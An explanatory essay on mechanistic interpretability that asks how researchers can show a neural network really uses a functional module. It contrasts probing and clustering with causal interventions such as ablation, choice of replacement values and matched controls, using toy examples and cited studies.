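# Causal evidence for functional modules in neural networks

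## What does it mean for a network to use a module?

In research on artificial neural networks, a functional module is a group of a network's parts that performs one identifiable job, such as adding two numbers or finding the opening bracket that a closing bracket must match. Engineers deliberately build some networks out of modules, but the disputed modules are those nobody designed. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are correct, and researchers then examine the trained network and report the modules they believe they have found. For modern AI systems, this research is called mechanistic interpretability. Much of its reasoning comes from the study of injured brains, where psychologists had already encountered the central difficulty that a region can be active during a task that does not depend on it.

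### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest design, the numbers pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (a common choice replaces negative totals with zero). The result is the neuron's activity. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one network input to the next, while the activity changes. A claim about a module can be about the weights or the activity, and the distinction often matters.

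Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into short pieces called tokens and keeps, for each token position, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the stream as a shared channel: every part reads from it and adds its own result back in. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

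$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention heads have added their part.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. It compares each position's query with the keys at the positions available to that position, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a much longer list of hidden units, applies the nonlinear function and projects the result back. Researchers call a head or a whole MLP block a component, and in a transformer "neuron" usually means one hidden unit inside an MLP block. A circuit is a small subset of these parts, with their connections, to which researchers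 attribute some behaviour.

The stream is a sum of the components' contributions, so a researcher can subtract one and keep the others. But subtracting it changes the input to later components, which changes their contributions. A component may also write something to the stream that no later component reads.

Many individual neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so one neuron may play different roles in different contexts. Each recurring way of working is called a functional mode. We can ask whether a mode does a particular job, just as we can for a group of neurons.

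### Three senses of "module"

The oldest sense of "module" is structural. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) treats a network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines, and defines a module as a set of neurons densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest. A standard score for this, called Q, is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were rewired at random. For two modules of equal size, Q cannot exceed 0.5.

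A statistical module is a set of parts whose activity rises and falls together over many inputs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that neither wiring nor activity statistics shows whether such a group corresponds to any function. They called for a functional definition of a module as a subset of weights responsible for a stated function, such as one subtask of the original task. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a system as functionally specialised to some degree if a function consistently recruits only part of it, and as modular if that specialisation is very pronounced.

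A group of neurons can be a module in the sense of being densely connected without being one in the sense of doing one job. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two densely wired halves of 100 neurons each and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received its own image of a handwritten digit, and the network had to name one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity. The halves need to pass only a single bit between them to solve this, so each could have specialised in its own digit. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways: by retraining a narrow readout from each half, by learning which weights each digit needed, and by correlating activity. At a Q of 0.35, with roughly 18% of the possible cross-connections present, the halves showed little or no specialisation.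 On the readout and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections left. These were small, hand-built networks trained on one task, and the threshold may well differ in others.

Shared activity isn't a reliable guide either. Two neurons can be active together just because the same input drives both. Csordás and colleagues add that a neuron may do little more than pass signals along, so two functions can share neurons but depend on different weights for their computation.

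There may be more than one correct way to divide a network into functional modules. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the idea of a single correct division, which it calls the One True Decomposition. Biologists explain an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and each of these is a mechanism nested in a larger one. The same may hold for heads, neurons and weights. The paper still distinguishes a model that merely describes regularities from one that captures causal structure. The second kind predicts what will happen when someone intervenes to change a part.

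### Observation and intervention

An invented example shows why that matters. A small network receives two digits, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 9, and must output their sum. Its hidden neurons fall into two groups, P and Q (the group has nothing to do with the wiring score). Each group computes the sum, so that one number, $p$ or $q$, describes its activity. P feeds the output. Q's outgoing weights are all zero:

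$$p = a+b, \qquad q = a+b, \qquad y = 1\cdot p + 0\cdot q.$$

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probe recovers the sum perfectly from both P and Q. Both groups also correlate perfectly with the output, and a method that clusters parts by their activity would put them together. More data of the same sort would not distinguish them, because $p$ and $q$ are the same number on every input. One could find the zeros by looking at the weights of a network this small, but in a large network a group's influence travels through many nonlinear layers, and inspecting the weights rarely shows whether the group affects the output.

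Clamping does. To clamp a group is to hold its activity at a chosen value whatever the input. Clamp $p$ at 7 and the network outputs 7 for every pair of digits; clamp $q$ at 7 and the output is still $a+b$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference: $\Pr(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ in cases where $x$ happens to occur, and $\Pr(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone sets $x$ from outside. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally likely, then

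$$\Pr(y=7 \mid q=7) = 1, \qquad \Pr(y=7 \mid do(q=7)) = 0.08,$$

since eight pairs sum to seven anyway. For $p$ both probabilities are 1.

Barez and colleagues conclude that when probes have high accuracy, this shows that information is present in the network's activity. Some of that information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later part of the network.

### Four separate claims

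"This group does addition" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

Necessity means that the behaviour fails when the part is removed. Removal here is ablation, which replaces the part's activity with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Writing $M$ for performance on the behaviour, Barez and colleagues score necessity as

$$1 - \frac{M(\text{part removed})}{M(\text{network intact})}.$$

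In the adding network, replacing $p$ with its average value, 9, makes the output 9 for every input. This is correct for ten pairs in a hundred, so P's necessity is 0.90. Replacing $p$ with zero gives a necessity of 0.99, because the network then gets only $0+0$ right, so the score depends somewhat on the replacement value. Q's necessity is 0 with either replacement.

A part is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is removed or made uninformative. Its sufficiency score is the fraction of the original performance that remains. With $q$ frozen, P still adds perfectly, so it scores 1. With $p$ frozen at 9, Q scores 0.10, which is entirely due to chance.

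A part can be necessary without being sufficient. The input unit that carries $a$, for example, is needed for the sum but cannot compute it alone. A part can also be sufficient without being necessary, which causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the output were the larger of $p$ and $q$. Setting either one to zero would change nothing, because the other would still supply the sum, so each group would score 0 on necessity even though each is sufficient. This is called overdetermination, and it means that a part whose removal has no effect may be idle, like the original Q, or may have a working backup.

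Specificity is the claim that intervening on the part affects its own function much more than other functions. Some parts supply something every task needs, so removing them ruins addition along with everything else. To measure specificity, Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The score is useful only if the controls are well chosen, and with no controls it equals 1 for any part that has an effect. The survey also recommends matched controls, which are random sets of parts of the same size, in tests of necessity and sufficiency, because removing almost any large enough set will do some harm.

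Reuse means that the same part does the same job in different inputs, positions or tasks. Csordás and colleagues distinguish it from specialisation and illustrate it with the expressions $a*b$ and $(c+d)*e$, which both need a multiplication. A network could route both through one multiplier or learn two. If it learned two, each might be necessary, sufficient and highly specific for its own expression, but the network would still have learned the same operation twice. A shared multiplier would learn from both kinds of example, so it could handle a wider range of inputs than one trained on either expression alone.

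### Double dissociation

Specificity is hard to establish by damaging only one part. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist who studied veterans with penetrating head wounds, gave the problem its classic treatment in 1955. Lesions of the temporal lobes impair the ability to tell visual patterns apart. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* that Teuber thought it premature to call the temporal lobes a visual area, even if the same patients could still tell objects apart by touch. Both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with visual discrimination more vulnerable to damage. A second lesion elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision would be better evidence. Together, the two lesions would show a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function A but not B, and damage to part B impairs B but not A.

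Teuber also tested veterans with peripheral nerve wounds as a comparison group for those with brain injuries, at a time when matched controls were not standard in human neurology (Hurvich, Jameson and Rosenblith, 1987, *Hans-Lukas Teuber*).

The most instructive pair of patients had opposite memory impairments. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat a short string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything bound for long-term memory first passed through the short-term store. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he said it was theoretically impossible. Davies describes how the two patients together shifted support towards theories with a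 second route into long-term memory.

Davies argues that double dissociation supports separate modules only as the best available explanation, so Teuber's phrase "conclusive proof" was too strong. Shallice described an alternative in which a single system serves two tasks. Performance on the first task holds up under light damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A lightly damaged patient will do better on the first task and a severely damaged one better on the second, which looks like a double dissociation. Researchers can rule out this explanation by checking that patient A does better than patient B on the first task and that B does better than A on the second. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce that pattern, provided that more damage never improves performance.

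A double dissociation does not prove that a network contains modules for the two abilities it separates. In 1995, David Plaut trained a network to map written words to meanings, using both feed-forward connections and recurrent ones (connections that loop activity back). According to *Commentary on Thomas*, damage to the feed-forward connections impaired performance on abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impaired performance on concrete words more. Concrete words had more semantic features in the training data and benefited more from the recurrent connections, so they depended less on the feed-forward ones. The two types of word did depend on the connections to different degrees, but neither set of connections was a module for one type.

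### P and Q in trained networks

Something close to Q occurs in practice. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, and on the harder versions of the task their correlation with true depth was 0.67. On those versions, removing the directions in the residual stream that carried this signal did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. So the link behaves like P, and nesting depth looks like Q but does not match it exactly. Further interventions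 on the queries and keys indicated that the depth and distance signals help to compute where the head attends, which they could not do if their outgoing weight were zero.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between what a probe can decode from a language model and what the model outputs. On trials where the model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739.

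Probes can also miss a part that matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image-processing transformer trained to count shapes. In its middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the positions of individual objects, but swapping in activity at those positions from an image with a different count changed the model's answer. For example, moving activity from one object in a two-object picture to the same object in a one-object picture changed the output from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activity there did not change the answer.

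Trained networks are usually less clear-cut than the invented example. A group's outgoing weights are rarely all zero, and the group might affect the output on some inputs but not on others. For any reported module, the question is still whether it resembles P, which the output depends on, or Q, which carries the same information but could be deleted without changing the output.

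## What can clustering and probing show about modules?

Researchers looking for modules usually begin without changing anything in the network. They can read every weight and record the network's activity on a few thousand inputs. A clustering algorithm can divide either the weights or the activity into groups, and a probe can show what information each group carries. Neither method reliably distinguishes a P from a Q, but both could still help locate the working parts, and several experiments have tested how well they do this.

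### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups using the weights alone. They joined neurons in adjacent layers by lines, each as strong as the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. To score a division of the network into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they computed its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

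Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the lines leaving group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the neurons in the group, of the strengths of all lines at each neuron. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves it, so low values mean well-separated groups. Finding the best division exactly is impractical in a large network, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering, which gives each neuron coordinates computed from the connection matrix and then groups neurons that lie close together. They usually set the number of groups to 12.

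Any network with some large weights and many small ones will divide into clusters to some extent. One control for this is to shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the shuffled networks too. In this test, six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions.

The absolute differences were much less impressive. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, with 90% of the weights pruned and the neurons divided into ten groups, the n-cut averaged 7.14, against 7.40 after shuffling. This means that about 71% of a group's connection strength led out of the group, compared with 74% by chance. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered this to 67%. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, described its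 trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, then tested whether such clusters matter to a network's performance. They clustered image classifiers by their weights or by correlations in activity, split each cluster by layer, and ablated the pieces one at a time. For each piece, they also ablated 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The pieces ranked among the most damaging removals more often than chance would predict. The average piece mattered more than the average random group in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, but less in a similar network trained on smaller photographs. The method seems to pick out a few important groups along with many unimportant ones.

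Hod and colleagues found little sign that the clusters specialised in tasks such as recognising dogs. Removing a specialised cluster should harm performance on some image classes far more than others, but removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group of neurons. Neurons in the same cluster did tend to respond to related visual features, since a single synthetic image could often strongly excite the whole cluster. Clustering by weights worked about as well as clustering by activity.

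Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the label was the last digit of the sum, so the network could process each half separately before combining them. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. The first version produced networks that were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies but not in absolute terms, which is weak support for the idea.

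Experiments that fix the wiring in advance and then measure function give a clearer answer. The two-digit networks that Béna and Goodman built in 2021 specialised only when their halves were almost disconnected. The published version of that work, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used halves of 25 neurons each and measured specialisation by probing, ablation and correlation. With a fraction $p$ of the possible cross-connections present,

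$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

The halves were only weakly specialised even when $Q$ was above 0.4, where fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remained. All three measures rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5.

Wiring was also only one of several influences on specialisation. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because one digit then revealed much about the other. When both halves received both digits, specialisation depended mainly on size and appeared once a half had too few neurons to recognise two digits by itself. It also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate, and a half whose own digit had not yet appeared started to specialise in the other one. The same 25 neurons could therefore count as a "left-digit module" at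 one step but not at the next, with no change in the weights.

### Clusters in the activity of a language model

Most recent searches for modules in language models rely on neuron activity. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to divide all of a model's neurons into modules without deciding beforehand what the modules should do. They ran three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a varied set of instructions. For each neuron $i$ and each text sample $j$, they averaged the size of the neuron's activity over the tokens in the sample, rescaling to make neurons with different typical levels comparable. This gives a table $A$ with one row per neuron and one column per sample.

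The method divides the rows and the columns at the same time. It assigns every neuron to exactly one of $K$ groups $U_1, \dots, U_K$, and every sample to exactly one of $K$ matching groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$. A module is a pair $(U_k, S_k)$, meaning some neurons together with the texts on which they are most active. The best division is the one that maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}}_{\text{activation density}} \times \underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}}_{\text{balance}}.$$

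The first factor is the average activity of neurons on samples in their own module. By itself, it would favour one huge module and many tiny ones. The second factor, the harmonic mean of the module sizes, falls steeply if even one module becomes very small.

There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to whichever group raises $\mathcal{L}$ most, then does the same for the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

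Yu and colleagues tested the result with a simple classifier. For each sample, they averaged the activity of each neuron group, which reduces the whole model to $K$ numbers, and trained the classifier to predict the sample's category (mathematics, coding, translation and so on) from those numbers. Its best accuracy on unseen samples was about 82% in each of the three models, while standard clustering methods reached at best 79% to 80%.

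This classifier is a probe, and its accuracy shows that the group averages carry information about the topic of the text. The lead over ordinary clustering is two or three percentage points. Accuracy also depends heavily on how many numbers the classifier receives, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it was around 60% with five groups. A high score on $\mathcal{L}$ does not guarantee an informative division. With ten groups in that model, the standard method with the second-highest $\mathcal{L}$ gave a classifier accuracy of about 65%, while k-means clustering scored lower on $\mathcal{L}$ but gave about 71%.

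A language model chose the modules' names by summarising samples that activated each group strongly. It named one of ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model "Algorithmic Programming". With 20 groups, this module split into narrower ones such as "Code Analysis & Debugging", and a general writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions inside the model. But I would expect much the same from the texts alone, because asking for more groups of samples usually yields narrower topics.

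The labels describe the texts on which a group is active. Reading them as claims about function requires a further assumption, which Yu and colleagues state explicitly, that a neuron with high activity has a significant impact on how the model processes a sample. Q in the adding network is a counterexample, and nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ would separate it from P. The algorithm also returns $K$ groups from any table of activity, including one from an untrained network, and other interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks. The objective directly rewards neuron groups for being most active on their own samples, so a heat map in the paper that shows this pattern is weak evidence of function.

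The main text reports no ablation or patching. It supports the claim that neurons in these three models differ in how active they are on different kinds of text. It also supports the claim that dividing the neurons into 15 or 20 groups preserves enough of those differences to identify a new text's category about four times in five. It gives no evidence that the model needs the "Algorithmic Programming" neurons to write programs, or that those neurons matter less for writing essays. "Decoupled" in the title means that the groups share no neurons, which the method guarantees.

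### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Yu and colleagues group neurons by what makes them active. One could instead group them by their effect on the output. If the two groupings usually matched, activity would be a fair substitute for function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares the two groupings in 249 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits.

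They called a measure of similarity "upstream" if it depends on how inputs drive two neurons, and "downstream" if it depends on how the neurons drive the output. The simplest upstream measure is the covariance of the two neurons' activity across inputs. A typical downstream measure compares the effects of small changes in each neuron's activity $h$ on the outputs $y$:

$$S_{ij} = \left| \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{inputs}} \sum_{o} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j} \right|,$$

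where $K$ is now the number of inputs. In the adding network, P and Q are as similar as possible on the upstream measure. On the downstream measure their similarity is zero, because changing $q$ does not change the output.

Lange and colleagues clustered neurons using four upstream and four downstream measures, maximising the modularity score $Q$ for each. The upstream measures usually gave similar clusters, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Training increased that agreement only slightly. The task was recognising handwritten digits, which may not have a naturally modular solution, so the mismatch could be smaller on other tasks. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that clusters of co-active neurons are also clusters with a common effect.

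A high modularity score can reflect mere redundancy among neurons. Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower the scores in the same networks by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, dropout raised the scores dramatically because groups of neurons became near-copies of one another, perhaps because this protected the network against losing any one of them. Such copying may also explain why dropout made the wiring more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

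### Selective neurons that matter little

A neuron that responds to only one kind of input looks like an obvious candidate for a specialised part. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They scored the selectivity of each neuron in several image classifiers as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

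where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average activity for all the others. The score is 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike and 1 for one that responds to a single class. They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less.

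*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that found the same result for single neurons but suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial when many neurons were ablated together. Redundancy could explain the difference. Overall error can also miss the effects of ablation. In other work from 2018, removing class-selective neurons worsened performance on particular classes, though not always the class for which the neuron was most selective, and improvements on other classes often hid the loss.

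Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by changing the training instead of the finished network. They added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded neurons' average selectivity. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2%. In another network, trained on a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Raising selectivity above its usual level made every network worse. They also checked that the penalty had not just moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them.

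So an image classifier can work without neurons that are strongly selective for a class. A network trained without the penalty might still depend on its selective neurons, since it could learn to use them when they are available and find another solution when they are not. The results also concern only selectivity for object classes, and selectivity for simpler features may matter more. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing neurons tuned to edge orientation did more harm than removing less tuned ones.

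### Information that a model has but underuses

A probe's success is open to the same doubt. A recent example comes from audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer questions about it in text. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied whether four of these models use prosody, the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. Prosody can turn a statement into a question without changing a word, so they used recordings with matched words that differed only in delivery.

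To see what information was available inside a model, they applied its own output matrix to the residual stream at each layer and checked whether this separated, say, questions from statements. To see how much of it reached the answer, they compared the model's performance under three conditions. It received the transcript alone, the actual audio, or the transcript with a written note stating how the speaker had sounded. The share of the available improvement that audio delivered is

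$$\frac{\text{audio} - \text{transcript alone}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript alone}}.$$

The four models and three sets of recordings gave 11 usable combinations. In eight of them, the correct prosodic category could be decoded from a late layer, but in seven of those eight the model underused this information. On questions and statements, three models achieved between 30% and 36% of the possible improvement. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, achieved none. Its internal activity separated questions from statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" for every recording unless the note indicated otherwise. One model reached 92% on acted emotions, so underuse was not universal.

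The unused signal could still affect the models' answers. When Peng and Nuchged pushed the activity in a late layer towards one prosodic category, the answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 comparisons. In one model, the share of angry recordings it recognised as angry rose from 37% to 100%. Strong pushes also made the models mislabel some recordings from the opposite category, so the intervention biased the models towards one answer rather than repairing them. Prosody resembles a Q in the adding network whose outgoing weight is small. A probe would give nearly the same reading whether that weight were zero, small or large.

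There are two reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. First, the written note is a very direct cue, so a model that generally trusts words over tone would respond less to prosody than to the note, even if it used prosody to some degree. Second, for questions and statements, the decodable signal in three of the four models was weaker than the headline scores suggest. A simple classifier could extract only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit, with wide margins of error.

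### Why description is still worth doing

Researchers must choose which neurons to intervene on, and they cannot find modules by ablating every possible group. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand, and language models have far more than a thousand neurons. Clustering covers the whole network at once. Filan and colleagues' method needs only the weights and no data, and Yu and colleagues' method can produce candidate groups that a researcher with a fixed list of functions would not have looked for.

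Candidate modules found by clustering are better than random ones, at least sometimes. Hod and colleagues' clusters were important more often than random groups of neurons were, and they recommend their method as an automatic screen that picks out sets of neurons for closer study. Many false alarms are acceptable in a screen if checking each candidate takes little effort. It is less clear how many real modules the method misses, because a function spread across several clusters would not show up as a candidate.

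Yu and colleagues' groups are specific enough to check in this way. If the "Algorithmic Programming" neurons are a module for programming, removing them should damage programming much more than translation or essay writing. It should also damage programming much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers would.

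## What does removing part of a network show?

To run such a test on the "Algorithmic Programming" neurons, a researcher would fix the list of neurons, decide what to replace their activity with, and compare the altered model with the intact one on programming problems that were not used to choose the neurons. The problems must be new because a search through thousands of neurons will always find some that look important on the data used for the search. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected parts of five language models using 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, then measured the effects of ablation on 200 other examples.

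Whether a removed part seems to matter can depend on how performance is measured. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an experiment that removed features (directions in a layer's activity) from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each feature responded to a particular name. On sentences where that name was the right answer, removing its feature narrowed the gap between the right and wrong names' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, by 0.67 on average. Because the gap started at 3.71, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts after losing fifteen features at once, and accuracy alone would have made the features look almost irrelevant.

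### Choosing a replacement value

When a researcher removes part of a network, the later layers still need a value in place of its output, and the researcher has to choose that value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that can result. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input, and only this damage measures what the part contributed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

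A small change to the adding network separates the two. Suppose P's activity is $p = 100 + a + b$ and the output layer subtracts 100, so the intact network still adds correctly. The table gives the average squared error over all 100 pairs of digits.

| Replacement for $p$ | Network's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −100 | 11,897.5 |
| The average of $p$, 109 | 9 | 16.5 |
| $p$ from a randomly drawn pair | the other pair's sum | 33 |
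| The best constant, also 109 | 9 | 16.5 |

A network that has to give every pair the same answer cannot do better than 16.5, so deletion accounts for 16.5 of the effect and spoofing for the rest. Zero is an especially bad replacement value for $p$ here because $p$ never falls below 100 in normal operation.

Zero ablation measures the effect of removing everything a component contributes, including any constant amount that it adds on every input. Mean ablation keeps the constant and measures the effect of removing only the variation. Neither is always right, because the constant can be part of what the component does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and it treats large effects only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*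 (2026) prefers mean ablation, arguing that losing the constant does extra damage and makes a head seem more important than it is.

An average can also be a value that the part never takes. If a neuron's activity is always either 0 or 10, later layers may be unable to use an average of 5. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeros and means both move a model's activity too far from what could occur. Resample ablation avoids this by copying the part's activity from another input, so it tests how the network performs when the part responds to the wrong input. Each copied value is realistic by itself but may be inconsistent with what the rest of the network has computed about the current input, which is why the error in the table doubles.

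Li and Janson's alternative is the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $\mathcal{M}_A(X,a)$ is its output with part $A$ held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. This optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the network could do without any information from the part. Any replacement chosen independently of the input does at least as much damage on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants, each at least as harmful as $a^*$. Any damage beyond that caused by $a^*$ must therefore be spoofing.

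Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablating components of GPT-2 small is due to the replacement value. They used sentences like "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Anna". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under the usual methods came from the replacement value.

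In optimal ablation, even the best constant may convey some false information, and the best constant for one task may not be the best for another. Researchers also have to find the constant by adjusting it repeatedly. The benchmark *MIB* (2025), for example, starts from the mean and improves it over at most 1,000 training steps. A safeguard that takes less computation is to repeat an experiment with several replacements, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does with three, and check whether the conclusion holds each time.

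### The matched control

Li and Subramani build a matched control into the necessity score by also removing a random set of parts from outside the candidate, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the candidate}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

Suppose the intact model gets 80% of answers right, removing the candidate lowers this to 30%, and removing a random set of the same size lowers it to 70%. The necessity score is $(0.70 - 0.30)/0.80 = 0.50$. The uncontrolled score of Barez and colleagues would be $1 - 0.30/0.80 = 0.625$, which is higher by 0.125 because it includes the fraction of accuracy lost when the random set is removed. If removing the random set had lowered accuracy to 32%, the necessity score would be 0.025, even though removing the candidate would still lower accuracy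 by 50 percentage points.

A score near zero can mean that neither removal does any harm or that both do a lot, so it helps to report all three accuracies. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the score was clearly positive for most tasks but low for Boolean logic, even though largely the same components had been identified as important across Boolean examples. A positive score for a task also doesn't show that the components are specific to that task, because removing the components selected for one task usually harmed other tasks about as much.

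Matching the number and kind of parts may not be enough, because the candidate's parts may write much larger values to the residual stream than the random ones, or sit at a more fragile point in the network. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a stricter control for a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Replacing a block's output with its average changes the residual stream. For comparison, they added the same change with its entries shuffled, which keeps its size and location but breaks its connection to what the block computed.

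In the smallest model, removing one block reduced accuracy on 50,000 photographs by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes did almost exactly the same damage, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba blocks, removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled change, so the test can detect the loss of a block's content. In MambaVision, removing a single block mostly measured how sensitive the network is to any disturbance at that point.

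### Carrying and computing

A part can pass a matched control without performing the function it is labeled with. Suppose the original adding network also has a relay R, so that $r = p$ and $y = r$. Replacing the activity of either P or R with its average lowers accuracy from 100% to 10%, even though P adds the digits and R only passes the result to the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a hypothetical language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron there responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Removing either one prevents the completion, even though only the neuron combines the words.

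To tell whether a part computes an answer or only carries it, a researcher has to compare the part's input with its output. R's input already contains the sum, whereas P's input contains only two separate digits. In a trained network, they could probe for the answer just before and just after the part. If the answer is equally easy to recover in both places, the part is probably carrying it. If the answer is easier to recover afterwards, that is weaker evidence that the part computed it, because probes can miss information that the network uses, as Huang and Chang's counting experiments showed. Attention heads are particularly likely to be carriers because they move information between positions, although a head also computes where to attend.

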